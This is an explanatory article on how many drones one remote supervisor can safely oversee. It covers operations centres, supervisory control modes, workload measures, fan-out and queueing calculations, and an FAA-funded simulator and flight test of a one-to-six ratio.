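# How many uncrewed aircraft one remote supervisor can safely oversee

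## What it means for one person to supervise several aircraft

An uncrewed aircraft, or drone, flies without a pilot on board. In the early years of commercial drones, the operator usually stood outdoors and steered one aircraft with a pair of joysticks while looking at it. Delivery companies now use aircraft that fly themselves beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), meaning the person responsible can't see them. That person sits in an office and watches over many flights at once. The job has several titles, including pilot in command, remote pilot and, in the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s proposed Part 108 rule for BVLOS flight, flight coordinator. "Remote supervisor" is a general name for all of them.

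Companies want each remote supervisor to cover more aircraft because every extra supervisor is an extra salary. Regulators have to decide how many is safe. In the United States that decision is still open. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the final rule remained under federal review. The same ratio, such as one person to twenty aircraft, can describe very different jobs, so a number alone is a limited guide to what is safe.

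### A shift at a remote operations centre

Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, opened its first US remote operations centres in Palo Alto and the Dallas-Fort Worth area. *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery* (Blanks, December 2022) describes the supervisor's work there. A supervisor works in an office and oversees flights that may be in Virginia or Texas. Wing's software plans each route. The aircraft follows it, checks its own health, flags faults and responds to contingencies by itself, so a normal delivery needs no human action during the flight. The supervisor monitors the missions, weather, other air traffic and system health, and answers alerts, without a joystick or live video from the aircraft's camera. A ground worker in the delivery area handles physical tasks, such as moving an aircraft that sits badly on its charging pad.

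Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, reproduced this desk for a simulator study with six of Wing's own pilots. It has two monitors. The left one shows Wing's aircraft, with the latest airport weather report in a corner. Most of the right one shows nearby crewed aircraft, located by their broadcast position signals, and a message channel runs down the side. The pilots looked at the crewed traffic more than at their own drones. That makes sense, because a passing helicopter is harder to predict than drones following routes already in the software. When a crewed aircraft came close, the pilot clicked on it for details, followed its path relative to the drones and decided whether to act. When the weather report showed high winds or low cloud, the right response was to pause the whole operation, which stopped further takeoffs. The supervisor's main command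 in the study therefore applied to the whole system rather than to a single aircraft.

Other centres give the supervisor finer control. Zipline's *Introducing the future of remote operations for commercial drones*, written before 2024, describes a centre in North Carolina where about a dozen people, mostly remote pilots, monitored deliveries in Utah and Arkansas. The pilots were to be able to override a drone's flight path if, for example, another aircraft entered the airspace unexpectedly. At a NASA research centre in Virginia, the operator loads the flight plan, launches the aircraft, observes the flight and lands it. The operator can also order an automated emergency landing, for which the software keeps a running list of the three best sites. Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues tested this set-up with one aircraft per operator in *MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with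 Humans) Ground Control Station*. They also pointed out that people who leave the cockpit lose the view out of the window and the feel of the aircraft's motion. A remote supervisor has only sensor data and perhaps a camera feed, and both can lag or drop out.

### Steering, approving and watching for exceptions

The term "one to many" covers at least three jobs. In the first, the person steers several aircraft. In the second, the automation proposes actions and the person approves or rejects them. In the third, which human factors researchers call management by exception, the automation acts by itself and the person steps in only when something is wrong.

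In *Autonomy Based Human-Vehicle Interface Standards for Remotely Operated Aircraft*, Olson and Wuennenberg placed these jobs on a longer scale that runs from direct manual control to full autonomy. They showed how the jobs differ using the example of avoiding a collision when another aircraft is converging with a drone.

- A person who is steering must see the conflict, choose a manoeuvre and fly it.
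- A person who approves gets a proposed manoeuvre from the drone, which waits for an answer. The display must therefore supply enough information, early enough, for the consent to be an informed one, and Olson and Wuennenberg cited research suggesting that this is hard under time pressure.
- Under management by exception the drone manoeuvres at once. The person has to recognise what it is doing and why, and then has to have some means of stopping it if the manoeuvre is a bad one.

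Olson and Wuennenberg thought this last arrangement might demand more of the human than approval does, even though it removes a task. They also noted that one aircraft can work in different modes for different functions. For example, it can report its position automatically while a human handles collision avoidance.

Supervising ten aircraft can be impossible or involve almost no work, depending on which of these three jobs the person does. Someone who steers can attend properly to only one aircraft, which leaves the other nine without a pilot. Invented figures can illustrate the other two jobs. If each aircraft needs approval six times an hour and each answer takes half a minute, the supervisor spends thirty minutes of every hour answering. That is feasible, though requests will sometimes arrive together. If the aircraft act alone and each needs a human once in fifty flight hours, the supervisor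 of ten is needed once every five hours.

A veto arrangement falls between approval and management by exception. The machine announces an action and gives the human a limited time to veto it. This is one step away from approval on a ten-step scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, which *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) reproduces. If the supervisor is busy with another aircraft and doesn't answer, a drone that needs approval waits, but one that is subject to a veto goes ahead. Missed answers are rare with one aircraft but could be common with thirty, so a company that moves from approval to veto to let each supervisor oversee more aircraft also changes what its drones do when nobody answers.

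Dekker and Woods traced management by exception to factory management, where Frederick Taylor advised in 1911 that a manager should receive only condensed reports, with the unusually good and bad results already marked. Engineers adopted the idea in the 1970s for people supervising automated machinery. Dekker and Woods objected that the engineers had blurred the difference between anomalies and exceptions. An anomaly is a departure from what the process should be doing, while an exception is a judgement that whoever is handling the anomaly isn't coping, or soon won't be. For example, a low battery on a drone is an anomaly. The supervisor needn't do anything if the drone diverts to a free landing pad, but it is an exception if the drone diverts to an occupied one. A simple battery alarm sounds in both cases, so the supervisor still has to work out which one it is.

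### Ratios, fleets and aircraft in the air

The operator ratio is the number of aircraft in flight for each person responsible for them, written 1:N. In m:N operations a team of m people shares responsibility for N aircraft. The NASA white paper *Considerations for Airspace Integration Enabling Early Multi-Aircraft (m:N) Operations* likewise defines N as airborne aircraft, and the word matters, as the settings in the Oregon State and Wing simulator show:

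| Simulator condition | Drones in the fleet | Maximum ratio setting | Average number in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 launch sites | 120 | 45 | 27 |
| 24 launch sites, low traffic | 446 | 35 | 31 |
| 24 launch sites, high traffic | 446 | 200 | 76 |

The ratio in the high-traffic sessions was 1:446, 1:200 or 1:76, depending on which aircraft are counted, and only 1:76 counts those that were flying. That ratio is an average. The number in flight peaked at 96, and averaged about 90 in the first week of the study and 62 in the second. Adams and colleagues checked their procedures and settings but couldn't explain the difference. A permitted maximum is therefore a poor guide to what a supervisor faces at a given moment. Both the permitted maximum and the number in flight differ from fan-out, the calculated maximum number of vehicles that one person can handle.

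The ratio also depends on which people are counted. Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025), the record of a NASA-led group of officials, companies and academics, describes a light show in which two pilots flew 600 drones, a ratio of 1:300. Four observers and a project manager also worked on the show, and counting all seven people lowers the ratio to about 1:86. At the same meeting, New Zealand's regulator gave 1:3 as the maximum for agricultural spraying. The difference between the light-show and spraying ratios doesn't measure the pilots' relative ability. One group of participants remarked that the same m:N could refer to "vastly different constructs" in different missions.

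A centre with relief staff and specialists has several ratios at once. It might have three supervisors with twenty aircraft each, plus a relief supervisor, a weather specialist and a shift manager. The ratio is then 1:20 for each desk supervisor, but 6:60, or 1:10, if all staff are counted. According to Aptima, NASA's Langley Research Center favours having one person take an "unhealthy" aircraft, such as one with a fault, and concentrate on it. If one of the three supervisors does this while the relief supervisor is unavailable, that person's ratio becomes 1:1 and the other two share the remaining 59 aircraft, or nearly 1:30 each. Extra people don't automatically help. A Eurocontrol official told the meeting of operations in which a second operator had caused confusion because the two roles were poorly defined.

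The working group has since dropped m:N from its name. Commercial UAV News reported in early 2026 that the group's researchers had come to see the problem as more than a ratio, because the density of air traffic, the size of the area and the human's role all affect how many aircraft one person can safely manage.

### Workload and situation awareness

If the ratio doesn't describe the job, researchers have to measure the person. They mostly measure two things.

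Workload is the mental and physical demand that a task places on someone. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. *A Remote Vehicle Operations Center's Role In Collecting Human Factors Data*, by Buck, Chancey and colleagues, describes how operators at NASA's Virginia centre complete it on an iPad beside the control station. They rate six scales from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. The performance scale runs from perfect to failure, so a high number is bad on every scale.

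The weights come from a separate step. Six scales make 15 possible pairs, and for each pair the person picks the scale that contributed more to the workload of the task. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picked it, from 0 to 5, and the six weights add up to 15. The score is the weighted mean:

score = (sum of each rating × its weight) ÷ 15

Here is an invented example, for a supervisor who has just dealt with a storm:

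| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Temporal demand | 90 | 4 | 360 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Performance | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 15 | 1,130 |

The score is 1,130 ÷ 15, or about 75. Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and take the plain average of the ratings, which here would be 58, so comparing scores between studies requires knowing which version each one used.

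No agreed workload score marks the point at which a supervisor becomes unsafe. A rise from 40 to 55 shows only that people found one condition harder than another. Some researchers set cut-offs on their own scales, but these can also mislead. Adams and colleagues estimated workload from wearable sensors, such as a heart monitor and an eye tracker, and counted any score of 60 or more as overload. The sensor estimates generally stayed in the normal range, but a computer model of the same tasks, judged by the same cut-off, predicted overload in every condition, with averages of 78 for low traffic and 92 for high traffic.

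Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality table for controlling groups of drones, uses the standard three levels of perceiving, understanding and anticipating. A supervisor might notice a helicopter on the display (perceiving), realise that it is descending towards a delivery route (understanding) and expect to pause flights in two minutes (anticipating). Some researchers measure awareness by asking people to rate their own, while others interrupt them with questions that have a right answer. The Oregon State team asked Wing's pilots which nearby aircraft was behaving most erratically, and whether they expected to change the status of the system in the next three minutes.

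A supervisor's awareness depends on how many aircraft there are and on how well they can be followed as one situation. An air traffic controller may handle fifteen or more flights, but Andy Lacher of NASA argued in Uncrewed Systems Technology (2024) that the controller is managing a single block of airspace. A supervisor whose drones are in several airspaces has to keep a separate mental picture of each.

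Workload and awareness don't always change together. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) reports an experiment in which people monitored autonomous ground and air vehicles for hazards. Touch cues, alone or combined with a visual display, gave them better awareness than the visual display alone, without raising their NASA-TLX workload.

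### Too little to do, then too much

The job is difficult mainly because the supervisor has little to do in normal flight and may have too much to do in an emergency. An average workload rating hides this difference. Someone who spends 55 quiet minutes and five frantic ones may give the hour a moderate NASA-TLX score, which doesn't accurately describe either part.

Quiet periods also carry risks. In the Wing simulator, pilots knew roughly when a new weather report would arrive, and it appeared a little over two minutes into a ten-minute task. A few had not paused operations when researchers questioned them at four and a half and eight minutes, probably because they hadn't noticed the change. These pilots were trained, their awareness was otherwise good, and their workload was normal. According to Aptima, regulators at the 2025 meeting concluded that people supervising highly automated aircraft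 need regular tasks to stay aware, and that this is relevant to how many aircraft one person can supervise.

In an emergency the supervisor has to decide when to step in. Dekker and Woods gave working controllers, pilots and dispatchers imagined incidents in a future system where aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would intervene only in exceptional cases. For the controllers, stepping in early was hard to justify, because nothing had clearly gone wrong yet, and it added to their work. If they waited, they had better evidence but had to take over while the situation was getting worse. Unlike those aircraft, a drone has no pilot on board who can cope for a while, so the decision may well be harder for a remote supervisor.

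Dekker and Woods also recalled a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants. The supervisors there couldn't see clearly what the automation was doing or tell whether their own actions would interfere with its correction of a fault, and they often left faults to grow. A drone supervisor in the same position would also have other aircraft to watch. If a company sets the number of aircraft per supervisor to suit the quiet hours, the supervisor will have too many during the few minutes when things go wrong, but a number that suits those minutes leaves the supervisor with even less to do for the rest of the shift.

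## Calculating how many aircraft one person can handle

The standard calculation compares neglect time with interaction time. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back to that level. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) set out the calculation for people directing ground robots, and other researchers have since applied it to aircraft.

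Suppose a drone has a neglect time of 10 minutes and an interaction time of 1 minute. It goes through an 11-minute cycle and needs the supervisor for one minute of it, so it takes up one eleventh of the supervisor's attention:

attention demand = interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect time)

Fan-out, the maximum number of vehicles one person can handle, is the inverse of that fraction:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

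Here that is 10 ÷ 1 + 1, or 11 drones. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) explained the "plus one" in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*. The supervisor can complete ten one-minute interactions while the first drone flies alone for ten minutes, and so can handle ten other drones as well as the first.

The fan-out depends on what counts as acceptable performance. Under a stricter standard, a drone's performance becomes unacceptable sooner, which shortens the neglect time and lowers the fan-out. Two regulators with different standards could therefore get different numbers for the same aircraft and supervisor.

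### Measuring the two times

Neglect time is harder to measure than it looks. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, put simulated robots at random places in a maze, gave them random goals and timed them until they stopped making progress. The resulting times were consistently too long. People directing the robots saw dead ends coming and stepped in early, and they often gave a robot short, safe goals because they didn't trust it with longer ones.

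Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or gets a new command:

fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time

The two versions agree if the robot keeps working while the person deals with it. If it stops and waits, the "plus one" disappears. In the example, the supervisor can handle 11 drones if each keeps making progress while getting help, but only 10 if each has to hover.

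Interaction time is harder to measure because most of it happens in the person's head. The person has to choose which robot to help, recall what it was doing, work out a solution and enter a command, and only the last step is easy to observe. Olsen and Wood therefore estimated interaction time from the fan-out. They gave each person 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and took the average number of active robots as the fan-out. They then divided activity time by that number and called the result interaction effort.

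Tests of the equation used three types of robot that shared one set of controls. If the equation holds, a smarter robot should raise the fan-out but leave the interaction effort unchanged.

| Robot | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Effort, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles | Effort, 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads straight for its goal | 1.46 | 3.06 | 1.84 | 2.88 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 2.77 | 3.36 | 3.38 |
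| Plans a path around them | 5.11 | 2.88 | 9.09 | 2.69 |

The differences in effort weren't statistically significant, which supports the equation. But the planning robot's fan-out rose from about 5 to 9 just because the maze had fewer obstacles. A fan-out figure therefore applies to a vehicle in a particular environment, so a company can't assume that a number measured over quiet suburbs will hold near a busy heliport. A smaller screen that forced people to scroll raised effort by 25% to 46% and cut the planning robot's fan-out in the denser maze to about 4.

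In another of their tests, slowing the bouncing robots down raised the fan-out from 1.6 to 4.4, since a slow robot takes longer to get into trouble, but interaction effort also rose. Olsen and Wood attributed this to people with more active robots spending longer checking them all and remembering what each was doing. A designer therefore can't measure interaction time with one aircraft and assume it will be the same with twenty. If it rises from 1 minute to 1.5 in a larger fleet, the fan-out in the drone example drops from 11 to between 7 and 8.

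### Adding the time aircraft spend waiting

The basic equation assumes that the supervisor notices every problem at once and is free to deal with it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped that assumption. They identified three reasons why an aircraft that needs help may go without it:

- **Interaction:** the supervisor is working on the problem but hasn't solved it yet.
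- **Queueing:** the supervisor is busy with another aircraft.
- **Loss of situation awareness:** the supervisor hasn't noticed the problem.

Interaction time already includes the interaction wait. The other two make up the wait time in the revised equation:

wait time = total queueing waits + total waits from lost situation awareness

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + wait time) + 1

Adding one minute of waiting to each interaction cuts the supervisor's capacity in the drone example by almost half, to 10 ÷ (1 + 1) + 1, or 6 drones.

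The revised equation sets the limit lower than the supervisor's time alone would require, because it counts some minutes twice. While one drone queues, the supervisor is helping another, and the equation counts that time as both waiting and interaction. Minutes lost because nobody noticed a problem are not counted twice, since the supervisor isn't helping any aircraft during them. Cummings and Mitchell presented the result as an upper limit rather than a prediction of exactly how many vehicles a person could control.

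To measure the waits, the researchers ran a simulation in which 12 people each supervised four military aircraft attacking air defences. Most participants were officers or officer cadets, and none had operated real uncrewed aircraft. The aircraft started with planned routes and targets, and participants changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that required replanning and one with 13.

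Three people used each of four displays. The first was a table of times, the simplest of the four, and the second was a colour-coded timeline. The third added warnings of upcoming busy periods and suggestions for rescheduling. In the fourth, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the participant objected within 30 seconds. Cummings and Mitchell called this management by exception, though on the scale used earlier it is a veto arrangement.

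Waits from lost awareness averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 for interaction and 35 for queueing. Lost awareness accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. With waits included, the predicted capacity for the harder session fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. It fell by 36% even when the computer did the arming and firing.

The display with warnings and suggestions backfired because people fixated on smoothing out future busy periods and missed aircraft that needed attention now. Some of the computer's suggestions also removed one conflict but created another. In the harder session, these participants did not effectively control even the four aircraft they had.

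The percentages don't transfer to a delivery company, because only three people used each display and the simulation ran several times faster than real time. The software also inferred lost awareness from inactivity, so it could have counted someone who was thinking without clicking as unaware. The more useful result is that most of the waiting came from unnoticed problems, which faster controls don't help with.

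### The supervisor as a server in a queue

Calls for help don't arrive neatly one after another. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, deals with this by treating the supervisor as a server, like a cashier, and each aircraft that needs help as a customer. Its central quantity is utilisation, the share of time the server is busy:

utilisation = number of aircraft × calls per hour from each × hours per call

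In the original example, each drone needs one minute of help in every 11-minute cycle. Eleven drones together need 11 minutes of help per cycle, which is a utilisation of 1, or 100%. A fan-out of 11 therefore assumes that the supervisor is always busy and that each drone needs help just as the supervisor finishes with the previous one.

The simplest queueing model, known as M/M/1, has one server, calls that arrive at random and call lengths that vary widely around an average. The average wait before help begins is:

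average wait = time per call × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

As utilisation approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the wait grows without limit. The table shows the effect with invented figures. Each aircraft calls six times an hour and each call takes one minute, so every aircraft adds 10 percentage points to utilisation.

| Aircraft | Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 1 minute |
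| 7 | 70% | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| 8 | 80% | 4 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 9 minutes |
| 10 | 100% | keeps growing |

Going from five aircraft to seven adds 80 seconds to the wait, but going from eight to nine adds five minutes, because a supervisor can clear a backlog only in spare time. If three calls arrive together, the extra three minutes of work take about 6 minutes to clear at 50% utilisation, 10 minutes at 70% and 30 minutes at 90%. By then, other calls have probably bunched up too.

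NASA researchers Saephan and Sadler (2025) applied this model to air taxis in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*. They studied one task, the radio calls that a remote pilot must make to air traffic control on a route between San Jose and San Francisco. They timed 1,075 calls from an earlier experiment in which pilots managed either 4 or 12 simulated aircraft, and found that a call took about 14 seconds. They then simulated 1,000 half-hour sessions for each fleet size from 4 to 12 to estimate how often calls came up. They put the results into the queueing formulas.

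| Air taxis | Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 6 seconds |
| 6 | 42% | 10 seconds |
| 8 | 55% | 17 seconds |
| 10 | 68% | 30 seconds |
| 12 | 80% | 56 seconds |

Tripling the fleet made the average wait more than nine times as long. In one simulated session with 12 aircraft, the pilot handled calls for eleven and a half minutes without a break.

These waits are probably too long for the calls alone, because the formula assumes more variation in call length than Saephan and Sadler measured. With their measured variation, standard queueing theory gives waits a little over half as long. But the model underestimates the demands of the whole job, because it leaves out every task except the radio and assumes that switching between aircraft takes no time. In the earlier experiment, pilots with 12 aircraft rated their workload close to the top of the NASA-TLX scale.

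### The 70% limit

Many researchers treat about 70% utilisation as the upper limit for a supervisor. Lee, Kolling and Lewis trace the evidence for this limit in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control*. In 1978 Schmidt modelled air traffic controllers as a queue and found that delays rose rapidly between 65% and 75% utilisation. Cummings and Guerlain reported in 2007 that people redirecting simulated cruise missiles performed significantly worse above 70%, and a 2010 study of people controlling several uncrewed vehicles found a similar effect. The missile and vehicle results are stronger evidence for the limit, because delays rise steeply in any queueing model as utilisation gets high.

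In Lee and colleagues' own experiment, errors rose in a straight line with utilisation, with no sudden drop in performance at 70%. Twenty-eight people set the speeds of aircraft in a simplified air traffic task, with breaks of different lengths between periods of work. The fitted line gives an error rate of about 28% when people were busy a third of the time, 33% at 70% and 36% at 90%. On that evidence, 70% is a reasonable working limit, but keeping a supervisor's workload just below it doesn't ensure safety.

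Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, found that higher utilisation went with longer waits caused by poor attention. Their simulation predicted performance better once they included this link. A busy supervisor is therefore slower to notice problems as well as slower to reach them, and the simple queueing formula leaves out the delay in noticing.

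With a 70% limit, the drone example falls from 11 aircraft to 7. There may also be a lower limit. Saephan and Sadler cited research in which performance also suffered below 40%. Their pilot stayed between the two limits with six to ten air taxis. But they doubted that limits from older studies of multi-vehicle control would hold for m:N operations.

For highly automated fleets, the formulas give oddly high limits. A drone that needs a human for two minutes once every fifty flight hours has a fan-out of about 1,500. A supervisor with 20 such drones would spend just over 1% of the time answering calls, and reaching 40% would take 600 drones. Average demand clearly doesn't limit a job like this. The supervisor also has to watch weather and crewed traffic, which the formulas leave out unless someone counts that work as calls. The limit may also depend on the chance that two emergencies overlap.

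### Testing the assumptions

Both methods usually assume that the vehicles are identical and independent. Crandall and colleagues offered a test for mixed fleets, which requires every vehicle's neglect time to be long enough for the supervisor to help all the others. Suppose a supervisor has ten drones that each need one minute of help. Helping nine of them takes nine minutes, so a neglect time of ten minutes is enough for the tenth. If one drone develops a fault and can go only four minutes without help, the fleet fails the test, because helping the other nine still takes nine minutes.

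The M/M/1 model's assumption that calls are independent is harder to justify, because a storm can make every drone in an area call at once. That storm would barely change an average call rate calculated over a month.

The formulas also assume that the supervisor works as well at the end of a shift as at the start. Lee and colleagues found no build-up of errors, but their trials lasted 20 minutes at most and participants could rest between them, so the result is weak evidence about an eight-hour shift.

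Switching between aircraft takes time too. Crandall and colleagues pointed out that a robot's performance can keep falling while the person works out what is going on, so the person has to turn to the robot before its performance reaches the minimum. Cummings and Mitchell could tell from mouse movements which aircraft a participant was handling, but not when the participant had understood the situation, so they couldn't measure this delay separately.

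In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) compared fan-out predictions with people's actual performance. Twelve people directed teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots, which had eight minutes to carry objects out of a maze before it "blew up". The number of objects collected levelled off at six robots, but people with six or eight left more robots behind in the maze than people with two or four. Crandall and Cummings put the true fan-out at between four and six. The lower end is more relevant to aviation because losses were still low there, even though larger teams collected more objects.

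None of the four prediction methods tested consistently predicted that range. Predictions from the original equation rose with the size of the team that supplied the measurements. Adding wait times made the predictions steadier but too low. A method based on robots' performance over time predicted three robots from most team sizes but five from one team size.

The main problem was that neglect time grew sharply with team size. People with two robots had time to spare and kept adjusting the robots' routes, which cut each neglect period short, while people with eight left them alone for longer. If a company calculated a ratio by testing one supervisor with two drones, the result would partly reflect how inclined that person was to intervene.

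### Separating the aircraft's ability from the supervisor's trust

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) tries to fix this by splitting neglect time into how long a robot can operate by itself and how long the human thinks it can. The robot's ability sets the upper limit, or potential fan-out. Actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the gap between the human's estimate and the robot's ability widens.

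Under the old equation, if a drone can fly alone for 10 minutes but a supervisor who doesn't trust it checks after 4, the effective fan-out is 5 instead of 11. If the supervisor trusts the drone too much and returns after 20 minutes, the drone needs help for 10 minutes before getting it. Better automation won't raise the effective fan-out in the first case unless the supervisor comes to trust it, and in the second case more trust would leave the drone without help for longer.

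In their study, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots one person could handle, and the new model was more accurate. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirmed the improvement in a new setting. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, extended the model to people who command robots in groups. Group commands allowed larger teams but made it harder for the person to see and direct each robot. That trade-off matters for drones because a supervisor can easily pause a whole fleet but may have trouble understanding a fault in one aircraft.

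Another approach is to predict the supervisor's workload directly. In *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson trained a machine-learning model to predict from pilots' actions whether a workload rating would fall in the upper or lower half of the scores. They used NASA data from ten pilots who each supervised 12 simulated food-delivery drones over San Diego and had to reroute two or four at a time when airspace closed. The model was right about 76% of the time for effort, 75% for mental demand, 66% for time pressure and 64% for frustration, compared with about 50% for guessing.

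The time a pilot took to send the first new route helped predict all four ratings. That time includes turning to the drone and working out what it needs, so the result fits Cummings and Mitchell's suspicion that reorienting is a burden. Chandarana and colleagues hoped that such a model could eventually spot an overloaded supervisor in real time and suggest passing some drones to a colleague, but it isn't ready for that. Because of pandemic restrictions, the pilots spoke their commands to a researcher who worked the controls, which changed the timing and the workload. The researchers also split the data at random, so they may have tested the model on pilots already in its training data, and it could do worse with a new pilot.

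## A ratio derived from a task timeline and tested in flight

Fan-out and queueing formulas include the time a supervisor spends helping aircraft but usually omit the time spent checking aircraft that are flying normally. An FAA-funded project included that checking time. Anzen Unmanned, a safety consultancy, calculated that one person could oversee six of the security company Asylon's drones, then tested the figure in a simulator and in flight. *Final Report for Piloting Multiple, Simultaneous UAS BVLOS* (Ljungren, 2023) describes the method and results.

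Each drone patrolled its own site, far enough from the others that they couldn't collide. It flew a planned route and returned to its launch point if it lost its control link or ran low on battery. If it picked up the broadcast position of an approaching crewed aircraft, it descended to a safe altitude. The person in charge, whom Anzen called the remote operator, still had to monitor every drone, be ready to take over, and watch the video for security problems. Six monitors showed the drones' video, controls and maps, and the weather and air traffic at each site. A backup supervisor in the same room could take drones over from the operator.

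### Building the timeline

Anzen started with a single drone and listed every task in a flight, from preflight checks to landing. Where the manuals gave no duration, experienced crew estimated one, and the team checked the estimates later in testing. The tasks were of two kinds:

- A periodic task, such as scanning a drone's instruments, has a maximum time between repeats.
- An event-driven task, such as answering an alert, starts when something happens and may have a deadline.

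The analysis assumed that an operator does one task at a time. Each task's duration included the time to switch to it. The operator had to restart any interrupted task from the beginning, so if a warning came four seconds into a five-second scan, those four seconds were lost.

The team then combined the timelines of several drones, moved tasks that clashed and looked for missed deadlines. The answer depends partly on the order in which the operator works. Anzen chose this one:

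1. Complete the preflight checks on all the drones before launching any.
2. When a drone is taking off, landing or dealing with a problem, alternate between that drone and scans of the ones that are cruising.
3. Scan all the cruising drones whenever a drone moves from one phase of flight to another.
4. Scan the cruising drones continuously the rest of the time.

Anzen considered only schedules that met the safety requirements. Among those, it prioritized awareness of the drones' condition, then awareness of airspace and weather, then simple procedures, and finally making the fullest use of the operator's time. A company with different priorities could get a different ratio from the same list of tasks.

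### Finding the largest number that fits

The final report doesn't list the scan times, but invented figures can show how the limit arises. Suppose a scan takes 5 seconds and each drone needs one every 30 seconds:

maximum number of drones = time between scans ÷ time per scan = 30 ÷ 5 = 6

With a seventh drone, a full round of scans takes 35 seconds and every scan is late. This limit applies even to drones that almost never need help, such as the highly automated ones whose calculated fan-out was about 1,500.

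The result depends heavily on how often a drone needs checking. If a scan every 60 seconds is enough, the limit doubles to 12 for the same drone and operator. The safety analysis that sets the interval therefore matters as much as the timing of the tasks.

The schedule also has to work when something goes wrong, and Ljungren did give times for that. When an alert warns of an intruding aircraft, the operator needs 9 seconds to respond, with 5 to process the alert, 2 to order a descent and 2 for the change of mode. The operator then checks the drone for 2 seconds in every 10 while it descends for about 22 seconds, holds at a safe altitude for about 104 and climbs back for about 30. Handling one intruder therefore takes up a fifth of the operator's time for more than two and a half minutes.

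In the invented example, the other five drones need 25 seconds of scanning in every 30, and the checks on the descending drone need 6 more. The total is 31 seconds, so the supervisor no longer has time for six drones. Anzen's real scans were presumably shorter or less frequent, because its limit of six also allowed for contingencies, including intruders at two sites at once. Anzen considered intruders at three sites at once too unlikely to plan for.

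### The simulator and flight tests

In May 2023 seven operators flew 26 simulated scenarios, which made up 52 test cases, with up to six drones each. The simulator used the same flight control software as the real drones. The researchers introduced 14 types of problem, including lost control links, failed monitors, lightning, low batteries and an operator who suddenly couldn't continue. Ljungren reported that the operators and two backup supervisors dealt with these problems without any potential safety issue.

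The flight tests followed in late June. Two people took turns as operator at Asylon's headquarters in Pennsylvania. One had been an operator in the simulator and the other a backup supervisor. Over 17 scenarios they oversaw 87 flights, 47 of them real and 40 simulated. The flights lasted 25 hours in total, including 11 hours of real flight. Only two or three drones were real at any one time, and the rest were simulated. Two of the real drones flew at Griffiss airport in New York State, and the third flew next to the headquarters.

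The tests caused no safety incident, but 25 hours is too short to reveal much about rare accidents. By standard statistics, it rules out with 95% confidence only accident rates higher than about one every eight flight hours. The tests are more informative about how quickly the operators and drones reacted, because Anzen could compare the results with its timeline:

| Response | Time in the model (seconds) | Number of events | Average (seconds) | Longest (seconds) |
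|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder alert to start of avoidance | 9 | 10 | 3.9 | 24.7 |
| Start to end of avoidance manoeuvre | 24 | 8 | 19.6 | 22.6 |
| Lost control link to return | 7 | 2 | 28.2 | 49.4 |
| Low battery alert to return | 2 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Loss of radar feed to return | 9 | 1 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Most responses were faster than in the model. The lost-link times are unreliable because the team measured them from conversations between the operator and a pilot at the site, and in one case the operator was busy talking to someone else. The 3.9-second average for intruder alerts appears to include descents that the drones began automatically, which makes it a weaker measure of human speed.

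These timings also cover only contingencies, while the limit of six rests on routine scans. They don't show whether the operators kept to the scan schedule, and at least once an operator probably didn't. While launching six drones in sequence, the operator was absorbed in checklists and in watching each departure, and didn't appear to check the drones already flying. Anzen's schedule required the operator to alternate between launch tasks and these checks. Ljungren listed the lapse among possible signs of fatigue, since weather delays had led to one run of flights lasting four hours. A timeline can show that a workable schedule exists, but it can't ensure that an operator will follow it.

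### Workload and the third intruder

After each flight test, the crew filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire. The median score was 23 out of 100, and the middle half of the scores ranged from 10 to 39. For comparison, Ljungren cited a 2015 review of published scores in which the median for air traffic control tasks was about 52.

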